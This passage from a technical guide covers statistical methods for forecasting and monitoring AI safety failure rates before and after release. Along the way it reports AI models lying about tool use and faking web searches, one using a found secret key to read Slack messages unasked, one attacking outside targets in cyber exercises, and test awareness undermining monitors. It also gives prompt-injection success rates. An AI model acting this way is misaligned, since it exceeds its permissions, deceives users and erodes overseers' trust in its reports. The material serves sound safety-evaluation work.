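
If a team runs 100 prompts 50 times each, it gets 5,000 outputs but tests only 100 situations. To estimate a failure rate across all traffic, adding new prompts is usually better than repeating existing ones.

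How to combine the runs depends on who might cause the failure. An average suits ordinary users, who mostly ask once. An attacker can keep trying, so for attacks the team should measure the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran this kind of test with 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as web pages to redirect an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

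Standard formulas assume that each prompt provides independent evidence, which is wrong if many prompts are versions of each other. Suppose a suite contains 100 basic requests, each reworded in 20 ways, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

$$1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.3 = 6.7$$

The 2,000 prompts provide about as much information as 300 unrelated ones, so the correct confidence interval is 2.6 times as wide as one that treats all 2,000 as unrelated. The team can account for this by calculating one result for each group of related prompts and basing the interval on how much those results vary. It should also treat several replies from one conversation as a group.

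### Changes that the average hides

A model's behavior can change a lot while its average score on a metric stays the same. Suppose two versions each refuse 200 of the same 1,000 borderline requests, but the new version answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is still 20%, but 60 requests now get a different kind of response.

Abbas and colleagues propose a statistic for this, the share of requests whose outcome type changes between versions $t$ and $t+1$:

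$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In the example, $D$ is 6%. A change may be an improvement, so $D$ only identifies which requests to inspect. It also can't detect a safe answer turning into a harmful one, because both count as answers. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness separately and testing each update on recent requests as well as a fixed set.

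The paper doesn't test the statistic on data. Randomness alone will change some results. If a model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on it 18% of the time. A team should first calculate $D$ between two runs of the old version, and investigate only if $D$ between the old and new versions is clearly higher.

Teams could save a lot of work if they could predict which prompts will get worse. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict negative flips, which are questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. For example, after one update, the Qwen model's answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from "blue whale", which was correct, to "howler monkey". They studied six updates of open models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion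 parameters, on multiple-choice questions, maths and programming.

The candidate signals included the new model's confidence in its answer and several measures of how differently the two versions rated the same text. None was best for every task or update. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while the differences between versions helped more often with harder maths and code. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

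Even the successful predictions were of limited practical use. On one multiple-choice benchmark, ranking questions by low confidence placed a flipped question above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time, but only among questions that the old model had answered correctly. A deployed product has no answer key to identify those questions. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

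Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, because this approach also discards correct answers from the new model. The programming tests were small. None of the tasks measured safety, so harmful replies might be easier or harder to predict. For now, a team that wants to know which safety prompts get worse replies from the new model has to run all of them.

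### Showing that a new version is no worse

An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions are equally safe unless the data provide enough evidence that they aren't. A small test rarely produces that evidence, so a team that releases whenever there is "no significant difference" can make almost any version pass by testing less.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new version is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin. The version passes only if the data rule this out. The team calculates a 95% confidence interval for the rise in the failure rate and checks that the whole interval is below the margin. The table shows three possible results with a margin of 1 percentage point and an old version that fails on 4% of prompts.

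| Prompts in the suite | Got worse / improved | Rise in failure rate (95% interval) | Statistically significant? | Passes the 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 / 10 | 1.5 points (0.3 to 2.7) | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 17 / 15 | 0.2 points (−0.9 to 1.3) | No | No |
| 100,000 | 1,700 / 1,500 | 0.2 points (0.1 to 0.3) | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of 1.3 points, or about a third more failures, so the test was too small to decide. In the third row, the new version is almost certainly slightly worse, but by less than the team has agreed to accept.

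OpenAI found that Astra did worse than Sol on hateful requests that combine text and images, and noted that the regression was not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak reassurance on its own. Readers would need to compare the confidence interval for the difference with the largest acceptable regression to know whether the test ruled out one large enough to matter.

The problem grows when a team tracks many indicators. If it tests 20 unrelated indicators for regressions at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. With non-inferiority tests, if a version that is no worse has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20. A sensible compromise is to let only a few indicators block a release, collect enough data on those, and treat failures on the others as reasons to investigate. The team should choose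 the blocking indicators before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to demote whichever one fails.

The pre-release test also needs a rule for inconclusive results. The rule could require collecting more outputs or starting with a small canary release, but it shouldn't count an inconclusive result as a pass.

### How many outputs a test needs

The number of outputs depends mainly on how rare the failure is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs about this many graded outputs from each version:

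$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 harmful replies per 100,000, the formula gives about 235,000 outputs per version.

| Old rate per 100,000 | New rate per 100,000 | Graded outputs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
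| 100 | 200 | 23,500 |
| 10 | 20 | 235,000 |
| 10 | 15 | 785,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 16.5 million |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 million |

A suite of a few thousand difficult prompts can detect a doubling of the failure rate if the old version fails on 1% of them, which is a good reason to use difficult prompts. A sample of ordinary traffic has to be about a hundred times as large to detect a doubling from 10 per 100,000. Testing against a small margin requires even larger samples. If the old rate is 10 per 100,000 and the margin is 10%, a version that is exactly as safe as the old one needs nearly 16 million outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of passing. Many teams would agree to a 10% margin without realising that they can't test it.

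These numbers apply only to a perfect grader. The grader in the earlier worked case flagged 109 replies per 100,000 before the rate doubled and 118 afterward. Detecting that difference from the flags alone takes about 2.2 million outputs per version. If people check every flag and remove the false ones, the requirement falls to about 260,000.

A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent outputs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound of about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, a team therefore needs about 300,000 outputs with no failures. If one failure appears, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the team needs about 475,000 outputs to make the same claim.

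A version can meet this standard and still fail the test. If the true rate is half the limit, or 1 in 200,000, the team should expect 1.5 failures in 300,000 outputs and has only a 22% chance of finding none. To pass reliably, a team needs a much safer model or a much larger sample.

The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's traffic. They assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. This gave an upper limit of 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the limit from the $3/n$ rule.

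### Estimating rarer failures

Some failures are too rare for random sampling. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one. The two main ways to estimate such rates with fewer outputs both depend on an assumption about conversations the team hasn't tested.

One way to detect regressions in rare failures is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards, as Pinterest does with posts. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier can pick out the riskiest 1% of conversations, which contain 90% of the failures. A sample of 100,000 replies from that group would contain about 90 failures, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. This makes it much easier to detect a regression within the group.

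The total rate is still uncertain because the other 99% of conversations also count toward it. If the team samples 100,000 of those and finds no failures, the failure rate among them could be as high as 3 per 100,000. The total could then be nearly 4 per 100,000, four times the true rate. To claim anything lower, the team has to assume that the classifier has identified nearly all of the risk. That is doubtful for a new model, which may fail in conversations that were harmless with the old one.

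The other way is to extrapolate. A team estimates the chance, however small, that each prompt will produce a harmful reply, and looks at how the highest chance grows with the number of prompts. If the worst of 1,000 prompts draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 10,000 prompts does so once in 1,000, the worst of 100,000 might do so once in 100. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses this method. It works only if the trend continues and future prompts resemble the tested ones, and neither is likely when an attacker invents a new kind of jailbreak.

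Williams and colleagues add that neither oversampling nor reweighting will help if a new model has abilities that old conversations never bring out. If the old product couldn't send emails, its logs contain no requests that would lead the new one to send a harmful email.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays recent real conversations with a candidate model to forecast its failure rates before release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

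1. Choose user messages at random from the current model's traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for every kind of failure and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
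5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. A real user would respond to the new model's reply, and the conversation could go differently from there, but preliminary experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

OpenAI applied the method to four versions of GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. More than half came from GPT-5.4 traffic, which OpenAI used to check the forecasts. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of failure. It says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

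The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the most convincing because OpenAI committed to them before it saw the results. It publicly registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers therefore call both sets of forecasts outcome-blinded. OpenAI ran the simulations for earlier versions retrospectively.

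### How good the forecasts were

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content (by a factor of at least 1.5), compared with 7 for OpenAI's hard prompts. It was wrong only about sexual content from GPT-5.2, predicting a decrease when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 turns. Only four of the 13 cases come from the outcome-blinded forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the hard prompts got two, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

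Forecasting the exact rate was harder. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were much bigger. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts next to the previous model's rates.

| Failures per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
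| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor was almost exactly right and would have been a valuable warning. The simulation also predicted that the model would encourage emotional reliance slightly less often, but the rate rose about 2.5-fold. A team with an objective of, say, 15 per 100,000 would have released the model and then exceeded its error budget twofold.

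The largest error was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches described earlier. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because OpenAI generated the simulated replies with different software from the real product. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem.

They also found that the automated search in step 3 would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. It was fairly common, so the result doesn't show how well the search would find rarer problems.

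Before the test, OpenAI predicted that the simulation would forecast failures better than a baseline that assumes the new model fails exactly as often as the old one. Each forecast's score depended on the probability it gave to the failures OpenAI later counted. The simulation beat the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). The original forecasts, made before the release, gave almost the same result (p = 0.64).

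The simulation's forecast was closer than the simple rule's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. As OpenAI argues, large changes matter most for a release decision. However, nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and the simple rule always predicts no change. If the simulation forecasts that a rate will double, the team has to decide whether the increase is real or an error in the simulation.

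The overall score also gives most weight to common failures. Fabricated facts and lying about tools affected the result hundreds of times as much as self-harm failures did, because self-harm failures were rare. A p-value of 0.66 is therefore poor evidence about whether the method works for the rarest and most serious categories.

OpenAI also compared the simulation with forecasts from its hard prompts. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but OpenAI had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation.

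Forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000, the actual rate could easily be 7 or 15. This is accurate enough to warn of a large regression but not to enforce a 10% margin. The error is another reason to run the old model in the same simulation, because many of the errors would then affect both models.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files or running programs, and each result depends on the agent's earlier actions. OpenAI can't easily recreate every computer system as it was during the original task. It also can't safely let an untested model act on real systems, because the model could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

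Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time of that conversation, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to some services. If the new agent made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result. Otherwise, it could run the command in the copied code or make up a plausible result.

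To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a language model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They based this experiment on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones.

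OpenAI used a similar method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 54,218 past coding tasks, it gave both models the same conversation and simulated tools, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Neither model reached level 4.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
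|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one of the level 3 cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The difference in severe flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally safe and no task produced a flag with both, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. If some tasks produced flags with both models, chance would be an even less likely explanation. But the counts are small, so the true reduction in flags could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

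It is less certain that Astra's behaviour improved by that much. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, which is less revealing in Astra, and Astra more often showed signs of recognising a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the result, although Astra may have recognised some tests without writing it down. The simulation was also somewhat less realistic than in the earlier experiment, since the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time.

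The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol in one category, searching for credentials. A team that compared only the totals would have missed this regression.

The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Ordinary coding tasks would rarely create such a situation, so even a very large sample of them might never reveal the problem.

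### Testing without private data

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI can't share them. As a substitute, OpenAI tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting their conversations be published. Williams and colleagues had three versions of GPT-5 write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly ranked two models by failure rate about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but would be a weak basis for blocking a release.

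WildChat's mix of conversations also differs from that of a current product. Sheahan and Carroll note that about two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six failure types most closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools. Even so, replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 revealed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations came from much older models.

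A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial high-stakes conversations, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations show how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. They also warn that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models, and they checked this only by switching to another OpenAI grader, which gave almost the same ranking.

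## Alerting on live traffic

Forecasts made before a release can be badly wrong, and developers also change prompts, filters and servers between releases. A team therefore has to keep measuring failure rates on live traffic and decide which changes in those rates are worth interrupting someone's work. Web operations teams use burn-rate alerts to decide this, but such alerts work poorly for rare harms. A cumulative-sum chart, an older method from industrial quality control, works better with small counts.

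### Burn-rate alerts

The simplest rule is to alert whenever the recent failure rate reaches the limit set by the objective. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains why this produces too many alerts. If the objective is 99.9% success over 30 days, ten minutes with 0.1% errors would trigger an alert after using 0.02% of the error budget. A team could get 144 alerts every day, ignore them all and still meet its objective.

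Google recommends alerting on the burn rate, which is 1 when the budget would last exactly the whole period. The share of the budget that a fault uses is

$$\text{share of budget used} = \text{burn rate} \times \frac{\text{length of window}}{\text{length of period}}$$

There are 720 hours in 30 days, so a burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget. Google suggests these rules as a starting point:

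| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page the engineer on call |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page the engineer on call |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

A team needs several rules because one threshold will miss slower faults. An alert set at a burn rate of 36 over one hour would never fire at a steady burn rate of 35, which uses up the whole budget in 20.5 hours.

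An alert goes off only if the burn rate is above the threshold in both the long and the short window. Requiring the long window ensures that the fault has used enough of the budget to matter, since five minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 use less than 0.2% of it. Requiring the short window ensures that the alert stops soon after the fault ends. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, an alert based only on the one-hour average would keep sounding for about an hour after the fault ends. The five-minute average drops below the threshold within five minutes, which stops the alert.

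For safety metrics, these thresholds may be too high even when data are plentiful. If a chatbot is exactly at its objective of 10 harmful replies per 100,000, a fivefold rise gives a burn rate of 5, which opens a ticket but doesn't page anyone.

### Why the rules fail for rare harms

Burn-rate alerts assume that there are many events in each window. Google gives the example of a service with 10 requests an hour and an objective of 99.9%. A single failed request makes the error rate for that hour 10%, which is a burn rate of 100 and uses 13.9% of the monthly budget. (Google's text gives the burn rate as 1,000, which doesn't fit its other figures.)

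A busy chatbot has the same problem if the team grades only a small sample. Suppose the objective is 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, the team grades 1,000 turns an hour, and people confirm what the grader flags. One failure in an hour is a rate of 100 per 100,000, so the burn rate is 10. Two failures give a burn rate of 20, which is enough to trigger a page. The next table shows what happens if the true rate stays at the objective and the team checks each window once.

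| Rule | Failures expected in the window | Failures that trigger the rule | Alerts per 30 days with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 over 1 hour | 0.1 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 6 over 6 hours | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 over 24 hours | 2.4 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 1 over 3 days | 7.2 | 8 | 4.3 |

The one-hour rule falsely pages someone three or four times a month. The short window hardly helps, because a single failure among the 83 turns graded in five minutes gives a burn rate of 120. The three-day rule fires in more than 40% of periods because its threshold is the service's existing rate. The 24-hour rule is the most useful of the four, with a false alert about once in 300 days. But if the rate of harmful replies doubles, it takes about nine days on average to fire.

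### Getting more from few failures

A minimum count removes most of the false pages. If the one-hour rule also requires at least three failures, an unchanged model triggers it about once in nine months. But three failures in 1,000 turns is 30 times the objective, so the rule now detects only very large regressions. Smaller regressions need longer windows, and a large product can produce many harmful replies in that time. For the chatbot with 100 million turns a day, a doubling from 10 to 20 harmful replies per 100,000 turns adds 10,000 a day.

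Pooling categories gives larger counts without a longer wait. Google recommends combining small services that are likely to fail together, and a safety team could combine categories that depend on the same filter. But a pool can hide a regression in one category. If ten categories each fail once per 100,000 turns and one of them triples, the pooled rate rises by only 20%.

Google also suggests adding artificial traffic. For a chatbot, this could mean sending a fixed set of test prompts through the live product every hour, with the same system prompt, filters and servers that users get. The team should chart these results separately. If a fault affects users but not the test prompts, thousands of good test replies would make the combined rate better than the rate for users.

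The team can also grade more of the risky traffic and reweight the results, as Pinterest does. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes dividing the traffic into groups first, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a badly calibrated risk score.

Suppose, as before, that the riskiest 1% of turns contain 90% of the failures. The team spends half of its 1,000 hourly gradings on this group and finds about 4.5 failures an hour. If it graded 1,000 random turns an hour instead, it would find about one failure every ten hours. If the failure rate doubles, four hours of grading the risky group will find about 36 failures instead of 18.

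Each of the other 500 gradings represents a large share of ordinary traffic, so a single failure among them raises the estimated burn rate for the whole product by about 20. Such a failure would occur about once every eight days. It is therefore better to base the fast alert on the risky group alone and use the reweighted total for weekly reports.

For the most severe failures, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon, a person should review every suspected case as soon as the grader flags it, without waiting to measure a failure rate. Google likewise accepts that a company may want to investigate every failed request if each one is valuable enough, but notes that the alert comes too late to prevent the failure.

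### Cumulative-sum charts

A rule that judges each day separately ignores much of the evidence. Six failures in one day may be chance, but five days with about five failures each are hard to explain that way when the usual number is 2.4. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from day to day. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page and gives the formula:

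$$U_i = \max(0,\; U_{i-1} + X_i - \mu_0 - K), \qquad U_0 = 0$$

Here $X_i$ is the number of failures on day $i$, and $\mu_0$ is the number the team expects if nothing has changed. $K$ is an allowance for ordinary variation, often about half of the rise the team wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when $U_i$ reaches a limit $H$. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days doesn't leave a negative total that would hide a later regression.

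With 24,000 graded turns a day and an objective of 10 per 100,000, $\mu_0$ is 2.4. The team sets $K$ to 1.6, so it subtracts $\mu_0 + K = 4$ from each day's count. In this example, the limit $H$ is 5 and the true rate doubles after day 4.

| Day | Failures | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 4, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 4, raised to zero | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 4 | 1 |
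| 4 | 2 | 1 + 2 − 4, raised to zero | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 + 5 − 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 + 7 − 4 | 5 (alarm) |

The chart raised an alarm on the fifth day after the change, even though no single day had the eight failures needed to trigger the 24-hour burn-rate rule.

### False alarms against delay

Raising the limit makes false alarms less frequent but delays real ones. The next table gives average values for the same chart, assuming that failures occur independently and that the team knows the normal rate.

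| Limit $H$ | Time to a false alarm | Delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 months | 3.6 days |
| 5 | 14 months | 5.7 days |
| 7 | nearly 8 years | about 8 days |

At a limit of 5, the chart gives fewer false alarms and detects a doubling sooner than the 24-hour rule, which gives a false alarm every 10 months and takes about nine days to detect a doubling. The table also shows that, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so accepting a slightly longer delay can make false alarms much rarer.

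Williams and colleagues found that failure rates also vary within one model's deployment, so real traffic is less predictable than these calculations assume. Suppose a team expects 10 failures a week and sets an alert at 16, a count that chance alone rarely produces. If a change in what users ask raises the expected number to 15 one week, the alert has a 43% chance of going off even though the model hasn't changed. Teams should therefore set alert limits by testing the rule on months of past data, and they should expect longer delays than the table shows.

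In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found a related problem in simulations of AI agents that learn from their surroundings. Charts with a fixed baseline raised alarms about legitimate learning, while those with an adaptive baseline missed agents that turned bad slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

It can be hard to choose one alert limit that suits every data stream. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on clinical risk models by introducing 48 shifts into streams of patient data. With the limit at six standard deviations, the monitor detected 40 of the shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients, but it also raised 27 false alarms. All 27 came from 5 runs on one cohort, while 7 of the 8 missed shifts came from another. At eight standard deviations there were no false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns that a degraded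 model would keep scoring patients for longer before being detected. It also notes that average delays make a monitor look faster than it is, because they exclude the shifts it never detects.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team tests the data once. If the team tests all the data so far at the end of each day for ten days, an unchanged model has about a 19% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Testing every hour raises that chance further.

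Some sequential tests keep their guarantee however often a team looks. One kind keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes with each graded reply. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives the factor for each outcome:

$$g(Y) = \left(\frac{r}{p_0}\right)^{Y} \left(\frac{1-r}{1-p_0}\right)^{1-Y}$$

$Y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $p_0$ is the highest acceptable failure rate, and $r$ is a higher rate that the team wants to detect. If $p_0$ is 10 per 100,000 and $r$ is 20 per 100,000, each failure doubles the score and each acceptable reply multiplies it by about 0.9999. The team raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the failure rate never exceeds $p_0$, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

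After 100,000 replies, the score would be about 0.05 with 10 failures and about 24 with 19. The guarantee holds as long as the chance of failure at each step is at most $p_0$, whatever happened before, so the replies don't have to be independent. A team that doesn't want to commit to one value of $r$ can average the scores for several values.

Such a test suits a canary release, which has a clear starting point, but is much less suitable for monitoring a product indefinitely. Suppose the team grades 100,000 replies a day, and the rate stays at 10 per 100,000 for a month before it doubles. By then the score is so close to zero that it would need about 25 more days to reach 20, whereas a test started on the day of the change would need about one day.

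A CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero, but the reset invalidates the strict guarantee. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore describes its resetting detector as inspired by these tests and measures its false alarms empirically. A safety team that uses a CUSUM should also measure its false alarms.

### Many indicators at once

If a team checks 20 unchanged indicators every week at the 5% significance level, it will average one false alarm a week. If it also splits each indicator across ten server pools, it will run 200 checks and average ten false alarms a week. People who investigate ten false alarms every week will soon stop taking alerts seriously.

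The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of indicators, which gives 0.25% each for 20 indicators. The team then gets a false alarm about every 20 weeks, but it misses more real regressions. For an indicator that normally has 10 failures a week, the alert threshold rises from 16 failures to 21, and the chance of catching a doubling of the failure rate in its first week falls from 84% to 44%.

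Grading a second sample before alerting is often better than using a stricter threshold. If 16 or more failures turn up, the team grades another sample of the same size from the same week for that indicator, and alerts only if it also reaches 16. The false-alarm rate for each indicator is about 0.24%, nearly the same as with the stricter threshold, but the chance of catching a doubling is 71%. The second sample reduces false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a faulty grader or an unusual week, which would affect both samples.

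One fault can trigger several alerts. A broken safety filter might raise the rates of self-harm, harassment and extremism content together, so the alerting system should combine the alerts into one notice that lists all three.

### Faults in a small part of the traffic

In August 2025, a routing bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The bug lowered the quality of replies, and Anthropic doesn't report that it made them harmful. But suppose a fault in a slice of that size made harmful replies ten times as common. Relative to the normal rate, the overall rate would be

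$$0.992 \times 1 + 0.008 \times 10 = 1.072$$

The total rises by only about 7%. If the normal rate is 10 per 100,000, the team would have to grade about 31 million replies from before the fault and another 31 million from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. In the affected slice, the rate rises from 10 to 100 per 100,000, and about 11,000 replies from each period would be enough.

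The team can only make the second comparison if it has recorded which server pool produced each reply. It should also record the model version, hardware type, app version, language and product. A random sample would need about 1.3 million replies to include 11,000 from the faulty slice, so it helps to sample a fixed number from every server pool. But monitoring more slices produces more false alarms and leaves fewer replies in each slice. A reasonable compromise is to monitor a few slices that could plausibly fail separately, such as server pools and app versions, and to examine the others after an alert.

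Overlapping faults in different slices can also be confusing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives the new version its own slice of traffic. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) treats it as a controlled experiment in which the developer randomly assigns users to the current or the new version. Both groups use the product at the same time, so changes in the news or the season affect them equally. Any regression still harms the users in the canary, so the paper recommends sequential tests, which let the developer stop the release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

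Limiting a release to a small share of users also slows how fast a faulty version uses up the error budget. Google describes a service with an objective of 99.999%, where a total outage would use up the monthly budget in 26 seconds. If the faulty version reaches only 1% of users, the budget lasts 43 minutes. Because a canary serves so few users, the team can't rely on the overall failure rate to judge it. A version that doubles the rate of harmful replies for 1% of users raises the overall rate by only 1%.

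*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers of language-model applications to try a new prompt on 5% to 10% of traffic and watch latency, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, but it doesn't test this advice. This monitoring is probably enough to find slow or broken replies, but detecting changes in rare harms takes far more data. On a product with a million turns a day, 5% of traffic over 48 hours is 100,000 turns. Even if the team graded every turn, it would have less than half the data it needs to detect a doubling in the rate of a harm from 10 per 100,000 turns.

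Short canaries will also miss harms that develop slowly, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, which may take weeks to form. After the problems in 2026, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that could make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

### Grading delays and private conversations

A server detects a failed request within a second, but a harmful reply may not reach a grader for hours or a human reviewer for a day. A one-hour alert window is of little use if confirmed labels arrive the next morning.

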